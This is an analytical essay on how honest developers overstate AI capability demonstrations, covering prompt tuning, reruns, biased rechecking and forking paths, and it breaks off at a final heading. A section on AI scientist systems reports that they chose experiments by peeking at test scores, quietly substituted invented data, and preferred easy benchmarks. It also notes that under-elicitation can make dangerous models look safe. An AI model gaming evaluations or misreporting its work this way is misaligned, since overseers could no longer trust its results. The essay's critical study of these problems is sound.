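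Prompt iteration is similar. In both cases, someone can, without being dishonest, choose among many reasonable options after seeing the results and report only the last version.

Kosch and Feger themselves say the comparison is imperfect. They argue that statistical methods are neutral tools that people can misuse, while a language model has its own biases, and its varying output makes misuse harder to detect. They conclude that researchers should mostly avoid using language models for data analysis.

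More importantly for capability demonstrations, rewording a prompt can make an agent build better websites, whereas choosing another statistical test cannot make a medicine work better. The improvement is real if it carries over to new tasks, and the developer can ship the better prompt with the product. New tasks are also usually much easier to obtain than new patients. Treating all prompt iteration as p-hacking would therefore condemn useful engineering along with overstated claims.

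### Hints from someone who knows the answer

Rewording a prompt can also give the system part of the solution. If an agent cannot get payments to work and the developer adds "the payment key is in the wrong file" to the prompt, the agent only has to move the key. The developer made the diagnosis, but viewers who see only the finished site will credit it to the agent.

A hint can raise a system's score without containing any information about the subject. Suppose a system guesses at random on questions with four options, so it gets 25% right. After every wrong answer, the presenter says "check that again", and the system picks at random from the options it hasn't tried. It now gets 50% right. A second round of this would bring it to 75%, and a third to 100%. The whole improvement comes from the presenter knowing which answers were wrong.

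A sincere presenter can easily end up asking for a second look only when an answer seems wrong, because asking feels pointless when the answer seems right. One safeguard is to send the same follow-up after every answer, correct or not. Another is to have someone who does not know the answers run the session.

Hints in the opening prompt are harder to spot. After five failed runs, the developer knows where the agent goes wrong and can write the fix into the instructions. Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, suggests how much this can matter, since the information in an agent's instructions affected its scores more than the model's size did.

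### Unequal effort in comparisons

Developers know their own system best and spend most of their time on it. When they compare it with a rival, they may have rewritten their own prompt dozens of times but used the first reasonable prompt for the other system. In the example with 20 equally good wordings, two identical systems would appear 6 to 13 points apart, even if the tuning had no real benefit.

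Giving two models the same prompt does not make the comparison fair if the developer wrote the prompt while watching only one of them. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) compared several models using a basic prompt, then again using a prompt optimised for each model. The rankings changed. On school mathematics problems, for instance, one model led with the basic prompt and another after optimisation. The paper recommends optimising every model's prompt before comparing them. That is fairer if each model gets a similar amount of effort and the final comparison uses held-out tasks. Otherwise, a model may come out ahead because its prompt fits the test best.

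Optimising prompts helped less on tasks the models already did well, so unequal effort probably distorts comparisons most on difficult, open-ended work, which is also what developers like to demonstrate.

### Stopping too early

A tester who expects a system to fail can make the opposite mistake, under-elicitation, which makes the system look weaker than it is. When the first prompt produces a poor result, the tester finds it plausible and moves on, although the system may have been capable of much more.

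In a sales demonstration, under-elicitation mostly costs the developer money. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it can make an unsafe system appear safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In a safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to match its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. That paper scored the policy 75% on this point and recommended more detail, such as how much computing power the developer would use.

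A clear recent case of under-elicitation comes from harmless puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles mentioned above, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did badly, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described failures of understanding, such as completing a level without learning how the game worked.

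OpenAI found another cause when it investigated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

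This gain does not look like fitting to the test, since the settings contain nothing about the games. Results for a newer model on a semi-private set of games, separate from the public ones, support that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. Each figure is the best of six reasoning settings, but that explains little of the difference, because the lowest score with OpenAI's features was 96.7%.

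OpenAI investigated the low score because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems, and its developers did not believe that simple puzzles were beyond it. Their sincere expectation of success led to a more accurate measurement. A tester who expected failure would have had less reason to check the harness. If the games had tested for dangerous capabilities, the score of 13.3% might have falsely reassured people.

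Testers of dangerous capabilities have good reason to keep rewording a prompt after it fails, because an attacker can do the same and may need only one success. Even a prompt that works on a single task can therefore be important evidence. But the result is still misleading if the prompt includes hints from someone who already knows the solution, unless an attacker could get the same help.

### What a skilled user can get

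Developers can reasonably defend a tuned demonstration as showing what a skilled user can get from the system. Customers learn to write better prompts, so a beginner's first attempt may reveal little about a tool they will use every day. Someone who needs just one website may also not care whether the prompt would work for others, as long as it produces a good site after, say, six rounds of rewording.

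This defence works only if the developer describes the skilled user. Viewers need to see the full prompt and settings, how many rounds of rewording the prompt went through, and any help that a person gave along the way. They also need to know whether the prompt comes with the product or customers must develop their own. Most users turn to the system because they don't know the solution, so a person who already knows it is not a fair stand-in for a skilled user.

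If the developer suggests that the result will carry over to other tasks, it should also publish the frozen prompt's score on held-out tasks. Giving the original prompt's score beside it would show how much the skill added. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited them.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels each clearly. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Someone choosing between companies' models might start with the 62.7%, and someone building a product with OpenAI's own tools would learn more from the 99.9%.

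## How do honest researchers come to overstate their results?

Suppose a developer expects an agent to build at least 60% of websites properly and tests it on 20 of them. The agent builds nine, or 45%. The developer reads the logs, finds that the test server crashed briefly, and reruns the whole test. This time the agent builds 13, and the developer reports a score of 65%. The crash was real, but the developer would probably not have opened the logs if the first score had been 65%, and nobody checks whether the server also crashed during the second run.

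This is asymmetric checking, which means looking harder for errors in disappointing results than in welcome ones. People also do it with news about their own health. Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had students test their saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency, using paper strips that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test.

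Checking a surprising result is often sensible, and OpenAI found a real fault when it looked into its low scores on ARC-AGI-3. The bias arises because nobody looks for the errors that raise a score. Suppose an automatic marker gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, and an agent actually solves 50 of 100 tasks. The marker fails five of the solved tasks and passes five of the unsolved ones, so the score is 50%, which is correct. A developer who rechecks only the failures corrects five mistakes and reports 55%. Each correction is accurate, but the score is now five points too high. Rechecking the passes as well would have brought it back to 50%.

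### Rerunning until the score looks right

Rerunning tasks can distort results more than rechecking them. If the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 20 tasks, independently of the others, it will succeed at 12 or more, a score of at least 60%, in about 25% of runs.

A developer who reruns the test "because something broke" after every lower score gets further chances, and these add up in the same way as retries of a single task:

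| Reruns allowed | Chance of reporting 60% or more | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| One | 44% | 54% |
| Up to two | 58% | 56% |
| Up to four | 77% | 60% |

The last column assumes that a developer who runs out of reruns reports the final score, however low. With up to four reruns, the average reported score matches the developer's initial expectation, even though the agent performs ten points below it.

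Software tests nearly always contain some fault, such as a slow server or a dropped connection, so a developer who searches the logs after a low score will usually find one. Rerunning the test for that reason isn't dishonest, but it biases the result if only low scores prompt a search. Developers could remove this bias by rerunning the test after every crash, whatever the score. The reported score would then estimate how the agent performs when the server stays up.

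The developer can get almost the same effect without discarding anything. Suppose they look at the results after ten tasks, stop if the agent has succeeded on at least six, and otherwise continue to 20. The chance of reporting 60% or more is now 43%. Most of that chance comes from stopping at ten tasks, because lucky scores are more common with fewer tasks.

As with retries, reruns gain less if the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

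### Ambiguous outputs, forgotten failures and good excuses

Many outputs are neither clear successes nor clear failures. A website built by an AI agent may work but have the search box in an odd place, or accept a payment without sending a receipt. If the agent produces eight good sites, eight broken ones and four in between, a strict grader reports a 40% success rate and a generous one reports 60%. Someone who expects the agent to succeed may see the missing receipt as a detail and count the site as a success, while a sceptic counts it as a failure.

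Wierda (2026) gives an informal example in a set of discussion slides, *Confirmation bias in AI experimentation*. A chatbot produces working code for fitting and plotting some data after ten minutes of back-and-forth. One reaction is that this is great, because the job would have taken 30 minutes by hand. Another is that it is useless, because the job would have taken five. Both reactions depend on how long the job would have taken by hand, which nobody observed.

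Developers can misremember how often an agent succeeds even if they judged every trial fairly. For example, if an agent succeeded in 20 of 50 informal trials over a month (40%), and its developer remembers 18 of the successes but only 15 of the 30 failures, the remembered success rate is 18 out of 33, or about 55%. Successes are easier to remember partly because people save them, show them to colleagues and build on them, whereas people often close a failed run and move on.

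Developers can also leave out a failure they remember, for a good reason. If an agent succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks and the developer excludes four failures blamed on a slow network, the score rises from 50% to 63% (10 of 16). Even if the developer is right about all four, the remaining 16 tasks may be easier than the original 20, because a slow network affects long tasks more than short ones. Bad luck is an even more convenient excuse, since every sampled output involves some luck. When an agent succeeds half the time, lucky successes are as common as unlucky failures, but developers have less reason to look for them.

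### The garden of forking paths

In the examples so far, the developer does something twice, such as running a test or checking a verdict. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis can be biased if the researcher would have chosen a different one had the data been different.

Gelman and Loken write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the researcher's choices, such as which people to exclude and which groups to compare. The test is sound if the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data. Trying many values of φ and reporting the best result is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do neither. They look at the data, choose the analysis that seems to suit it and run only that one, so φ depends on the data and the result is T(y; φ(y)). When critics object, these researchers think they are being accused of fishing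 and truthfully reply that they ran one analysis.

In one of Gelman and Loken's examples, a researcher predicts that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. The researcher could suggest that men are more ideological if the pattern appears only among men, or that women are more sensitive to context if it appears only among women. Either finding would seem to confirm the theory, and the researcher would need to run only one test to get it.

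The 20 websites offer similar choices. Suppose they are five shops, five booking sites, five forums and five games. The agent builds half of them overall, but four of the five booking sites. Its developer remembers that the training data contained a lot of booking software and announces that the agent is good at booking sites. If the agent's true success rate were 50% on every kind of site, it would have a 19% chance of building at least four of the five sites of a kind chosen in advance, and a 56% chance of doing that well on at least one of the four kinds. The developer made only one comparison, for a plausible reason, but could have found an equally plausible reason to single out shops if the agent had done well on those.

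Holding a belief before the test does not solve this problem. Gelman and Loken discuss a well-known paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen but not of other pictures. Bem and two colleagues answered critics that this hypothesis came from earlier research, not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken accept that account of the motive, but reply that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones, and that students doing unusually badly with erotic pictures would also have fitted the theory. A developer's hypothesis that an agent is good at building websites is at least as flexible.

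It can be fair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw. Gelman and Loken admit that this sounds paradoxical, but a p-value also depends on data that did not occur, because it measures how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme. Likewise, the meaning of one successful film of a demonstration depends on whether the developer would have published a failure.

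They argue from published examples and don't measure how often forking paths lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They also say the problem would be small when real differences and samples are large and there is little measurement error. If a new agent builds 95 out of 100 sites and the old one built five, no reasonable choice of analysis could reverse the comparison.

### Rats, patients and blinded judges

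Psychologists have tested directly whether an experimenter's expectations change the result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) gave 12 students five rats each to train in a simple maze. They told half the students that their rats were bred to be good at mazes and the other half that their rats were bred to be bad at them, but the rats were ordinary and the labels were arbitrary. Over five days of ten runs each, the rats labeled "bright" averaged 2.3 correct runs a day and those labeled "dull" averaged 1.5.

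The students who believed they had bright rats also said they handled them more, and more gently. The rats may therefore have really learned better, and the students may have correctly reported a difference that their own expectations caused. Similarly, a developer who believes in a language model may give it clearer instructions, more time and better follow-up questions, which can improve its results.

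Twelve students are a small sample, and the evidence for the wider claim about experimenters' expectations is mixed. *Five Attempts to Replicate the Experimenter Bias Effect* (Barber et al., 1969) used another of Rosenthal's set-ups, in which experimenters ask people to rate photographs of faces, and none of the five attempts reproduced the effect. The rat experiment therefore shows that an expectation can influence a result, but not that it usually does.

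Medicine provides better evidence about judging. In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the outcomes, but only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% (uncertainty range 4% to 57%). Because both sets of assessors worked on the same trials, differences between treatments or hospitals cannot explain the gap.

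A later and much larger study, *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), found no clear effect. The researchers, who included Hróbjartsson, compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. On average the two groups gave similar results, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias. Comparing different trials is a weaker method than having two assessors judge the same patients, since trials differ in many other ways, but the result is a reason not to apply the 36% figure everywhere.

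For AI developers, these trials matter most when a person judges whether an output, such as a home page design or a report, is good enough. They matter little when a program either passes or fails an automatic test, although someone still chose the test and may have rerun it.

### One question, 71 teams

The choice of analysis is harder to study than the judging of patients, because outsiders rarely see the alternatives a researcher considered. In one experiment, 158 social scientists in 71 teams received the same data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The organisers first asked the researchers whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

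*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that the estimates leaned towards the teams' own politics. Among estimates by anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive. For pro-immigration teams, the corresponding figures were 2.8% and 5.9%. Five decisions about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two camps. Other participants, who rated each team's approach without knowing whose it was, scored both camps' approaches lower than those of moderate teams.

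The raw difference between the average estimates of anti-immigration and pro-immigration teams was small. It became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' backgrounds, mainly their academic disciplines. Then, moving from an anti-immigration to a pro-immigration team was like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates.

Breznau also co-wrote an earlier analysis of this experiment, which concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. It compared teams while holding their modelling choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect of ideology, because ideology affects the results through those choices.

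Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but did not reach the same conclusion. They say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once the error is corrected. The effect also disappears when they use the outcome measure and weights from the earlier analysis.

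In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no need for a correction. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) point out that the two critics have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and suggest that the critics' own choices may be biased.

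A result that depends on how researchers code four of 71 teams is too fragile to show how strongly prior views shape findings. The experiment does show convincingly that competent people can get very different answers from the same data, so their views could affect the results. The experiment also concerns preferences more than expectations. Borjas and Breznau found much the same association after adjusting for whether researchers believed the hypothesis, so those preferences are only loosely comparable to a developer's honest prediction about an agent.

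### What programmers expected from AI

A closer comparison comes from a trial in which programmers predicted how much AI would help them and then had their work timed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 programmers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

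| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers were slower with AI, but the experience hardly changed their belief that it made them faster. One likely reason is that each of them did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A developer watching an agent finish a website also doesn't see how long the work would have taken without it.

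The measured slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%, and it doesn't describe current AI. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on mature projects that they knew very well and that had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that other settings and later models could give different results. The gap of about 40 points between belief and measurement is more relevant here, because it occurred among people who used AI products and had no need to promote them. The trial cannot show how large the gap is among people who build such products, who know their systems better but also have more reason to admire them.

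METR began a second trial in August 2025, and this time the programmers' expectations distorted the experiment. As METR (2026) reported in February, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most.

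Measured task time with AI fell by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. In this case, programmers' sincere belief that AI works well made it look worse, because those who believed this left the sample. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from working without AI on half their tasks.

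The programmers could partly predict which tasks AI would help with, though they misjudged by how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't measure how either model compares with working without AI, but it found a large gain from the better model that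 participants' choice of tasks can't explain.

Knowing about the bias may help people correct for it. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff remember the first trial and adjust their estimates towards the truth. But they may adjust too far, or do work that AI helps with less.

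Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may be unusual in other ways.

### Selection where nobody hopes for anything

All the people in these studies had beliefs or wishes that could influence them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for similar errors in AI scientist systems, which plan experiments, run them and write up the results. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training. The task was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or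 rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one set of examples, use a second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and save a third (the test set) for a single final measurement. Choosing a version by its test score inflates that score, as happens whenever the best of several scores is reported. Both AI scientist systems produce several candidate experiments and pick one using an automatic scoring step that has access to the test results.

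Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects. The candidate that did best in training and validation also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones:

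| System and candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in validation | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation results almost half the time when that candidate's test score looked good. The experiment reversed the scores, which is artificial because a candidate that does well in validation usually does well on the test set too. The ordinary bias is therefore smaller than the table might suggest, and the experiment did not measure how many points this bias adds to a published score.

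The systems also did less than a determined cheat would have. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on test data or reported only the more favorable of two accuracy measures. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set and didn't always say so in the finished paper. In one experiment, random errors in the answer key meant that no valid method should score much above 70% or 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, all of which had used substitute data.

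The AI Scientist v2 also preferred easy tests when it could see the best scores that earlier methods had achieved. Among the plans that named specific datasets, 47% of the choices were then from the easiest group, compared with 18% when the system saw only the datasets' names. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, which is careless but doesn't favour good results.

Selection can thus bias a result even when nobody is hoping for that result at the time. But people designed the scoring steps, and the language models learned from papers that people wrote, so the systems may have inherited human habits. Both systems are also 2025 designs running on models that are now old, and newer systems may choose differently.

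### Belief or incentive?

A simpler explanation for overstated results is that people benefit from them. Researchers have salaries and shares at stake, and an impressive result can also make their careers. On this view, "sincere expectation" is mostly a flattering way to describe self-interest.

The evidence above suggests that people can overstate results without much to gain. METR paid the programmers in its first trial by the hour, whether or not AI helped them. Economists overestimated the speedup as much as machine-learning experts did, although METR gave both groups an incentive to forecast accurately. The AI scientist systems also overstate results, and they earn no money. Money may still be the main cause of the bias inside an AI company.

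Surveys of company staff cannot establish why they are more optimistic about AI than the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's employees and a sample of US adults about AI. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. 59% of the employees said that AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Employees may hold these views because they own shares, or they may have joined the company because they already held them. They may also be right, since they know the technology well and do work that suits it.

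Incentives can also bias what the public sees even when every researcher is honest. If ten teams at a company each test a product carefully and the marketing department publicises only the best result, the public sees an unrepresentative result, although no team chose which one to publicise. Deadlines also bias which results get checked. A team with one day left before a launch will use it to recheck the test that went badly rather than the ones that went well, even if nobody had expected that test to go well.

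An experiment could separate the effect of belief from the effect of money. Researchers would give several hundred evaluators the same agent and the same logs, but tell half of them that the agent is a leading model and the other half that it is an old, weak one. Half of each group would earn a bonus for a high score and the rest a bonus for an accurate one. The researchers would then record how many failures each evaluator rechecked, how many reruns they ordered and what score they reported. If belief matters, the label should change the scores even among people paid for accuracy. The type of bonus should also change them if money matters, even among people who expect the agent to fail, and both effects could easily appear together.

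Records from inside companies would also help distinguish sincere expectation from incentives. If developers' private forecasts and internal reports are as optimistic as their announcements, they probably believe what they publish. If the private estimates are much lower, sincere expectation cannot be the explanation. Tests for dangerous capabilities are especially informative because a low score on them is commercially convenient. Developers who sincerely expect their model to be powerful should distrust a low score on such a test and look for faults. If they investigate low scores on coding tests but accept low scores on tests of help with cyberattacks, incentives are the more likely cause.

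A developer can count every run, decide in advance what justifies a rerun, check a random sample of successes as well as failures, and have someone grade the outputs without knowing which system produced them. These steps stop hopeful developers from fooling themselves and give self-interested ones fewer ways to bias the result. Publishing the plan before the test makes it harder to change later.

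The motive matters more for enforcement. A sincere developer will probably follow such rules once they see the need, while someone who wants to mislead can hide runs or break the rules. Outsiders then need to see what happened, whatever the reason. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of error in the AI scientists' projects, half of which contained the error in question. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time and caught 67% of the cases of selection by test score, up from 32%. It also raised false alarms on 27% of the projects without that error, so a person would still have to check what it flagged.

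## Which public demonstrations looked weaker once outsiders examined them?

Outsiders rarely see a company's logs, but they can sometimes check a public claim against published code, old papers or their own attempts. The six claims below looked weaker after such a check. Some were sincere overreading, where the people who made the claim believed it. Others were editing for presentation, where the system did what viewers saw but the account left out something they needed to know. Only one comes close to staging, because of a single sentence. All six drew complaints, and few people write about demonstrations that hold up, so we can't tell from these cases how often demonstrations mislead.

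### Problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website and marks as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and partial results on 11 others. Many readers thought the model had produced ten new proofs.

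Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution (The Decoder).

The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first post sounded modest. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", and Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". Weil could have caught the mistake by checking the solutions, since each was in somebody else's paper. The post also left out how many problems the researchers had tried.

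OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. Weil's error looks sincere, because someone trying to deceive people would probably have avoided a claim that the website's owner could refute within hours. The case of Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, is less clear. The Decoder points out that he knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Bubeck said readers had misunderstood, but Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of OpenAI, doesn't believe him. The phrase is literally true of a literature search, so the wording alone doesn't show whether Bubeck meant to mislead.

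Two months later, two people outside the AI companies made a similar mistake. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university before finishing, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved on its own before humans did. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

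Barreto's claim is the clearest case of someone sincerely reading too much into a result. Barreto hedged the claim, published the proof and accepted the correction immediately. The mistake was also smaller than OpenAI's, because GPT-5.2 did write out a proof, although it may have learned the argument in training.

### A browser that did not compile

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, published a blog post about a web browser that hundreds of AI agents had built "from scratch". The agents had run for almost a week and written more than a million lines of code. Cursor linked to the code and included a short video of web pages in the browser. A post by the company's chief executive, Michael Truell, got more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Truell wrote only that the browser "kind of works", but a headline in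 The Decoder called it "a working browser".

Two days after the blog post, a programmer tried to compile the code into a runnable program and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that none of the last 100 versions the programmer looked at compiled cleanly. Cursor had not published build instructions or identified the version shown in the video, so viewers could not tell whether the browser usually worked or had worked only at certain moments.

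Embedding-shapes was probably wrong to suspect that the agents had never run the compiler. Cursor soon added build instructions, and by 19 January Willison had followed them and opened a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page was recognisable, although a huge plus sign appeared near the search button.

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, answered many of the objections in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Lin said that requiring every version to compile would have slowed the agents down, so the team tolerated small errors that other agents soon fixed. This could explain the failed builds, because if there is always an error somewhere, no version compiles, even if each error lasts only a few minutes. Lin believed the agents saved thousands of changes an hour at their peak. At that rate, 100 versions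 would cover only a few minutes of work.

The interview also gave details that viewers of the video could not have known. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was switched off because the agents had not finished that part. They had also used existing libraries for some jobs, including part of the page layout, because Lin had not told them how much to write themselves. According to Goldman's headline, the agents had worked "with no human help". That was accurate within a run, which Lin could stop but not steer. But Lin had started the project in November and developed the agents' control software alongside it, and so had shaped the set-up before the week-long run.

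This looks like editing for presentation. The browser was real, and embedding-shapes concedes that Cursor never explicitly claimed it worked. There is no evidence that Cursor intended to mislead anyone. It published the code, so outsiders could check it, and it also described approaches that had failed.

Later work raised a different doubt about whether Cursor's browser needed hundreds of agents. Embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, spent three days building another browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it had 20,000 lines of code and displayed pages well. AI could therefore help build a basic browser, as Cursor's video suggested. The two projects are not directly comparable, however, because a skilled programmer guided the single agent throughout.

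The amount of code was also a poor sign of progress. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees. The company sells the software that produced this rating, but it also called the browser an impressive experiment.

### The freelance job

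Cognition introduced Devin, an agent that writes software, in March 2024. The announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), included a series of short videos. One showed Devin doing a job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Devin ran an image-analysis program, fixed errors along the way and wrote a report. Many viewers concluded that Devin could already earn money as a freelancer.

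80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises what programmers found when they examined Cognition's demonstration of Devin. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running the program on a rented Amazon server. Cognition left out that request, giving Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement and telling it to work out the rest, so Devin completed a different task. One of the errors it fixed was in a file it had created itself. Devin also took many hours, while a programmer who attempted the actual job needed about 30 minutes.

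The film did not reveal how Cognition chose the job or how many others it had tried. The words "road damage" were visible in the search box, so someone had searched for a particular kind of work. 80 Level's article includes no reply from Cognition.

Most of this fits editing for presentation, since Devin did the work on screen. The programmer Carl Brown, whose YouTube channel published the best-known criticism, called that work "kind of impressive". But Tangermann reports in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* that Brown also said Cognition had promised that viewers would see Devin get paid, and called that "just a lie". Cognition must have known whether a client had paid, so if none had, a sincere belief in Devin's ability could not excuse the claim. Brown's accusation does not prove that no one paid, so the question remains open.

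Cognition's announcement included a better measure of Devin's ability below the videos. Devin solved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source software. The best earlier system had solved 1.96%. Cognition had disclosed that Devin was a large advance and that it usually failed, but the videos showed only its successes.

Devin became generally available in December 2024, and two outside tests came out within weeks. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe 20 tasks that they and their colleagues at the research company Answer.AI gave it. Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14, and gave inconclusive results on three. With so few tasks, its true success rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Some verdicts were debatable. One success was a research task for which Devin's sample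 code did not fully work, and one inconclusive result came from a task that turned out to be impossible.

The first two tasks both succeeded. If the three successes had been spread randomly over the 20 tasks, the chance of this would have been only about 1.6%, so the team probably began with easier work. If they had stopped there, they could have sincerely reported that Devin did everything they asked.

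The other test covered ten tasks on a chat application. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports one full success, on the simplest task, and one partial success. Across both tests, Devin fully succeeded at four of 30 tasks (13%). This is very close to its SWE-bench score, but the tasks were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Two announced scores

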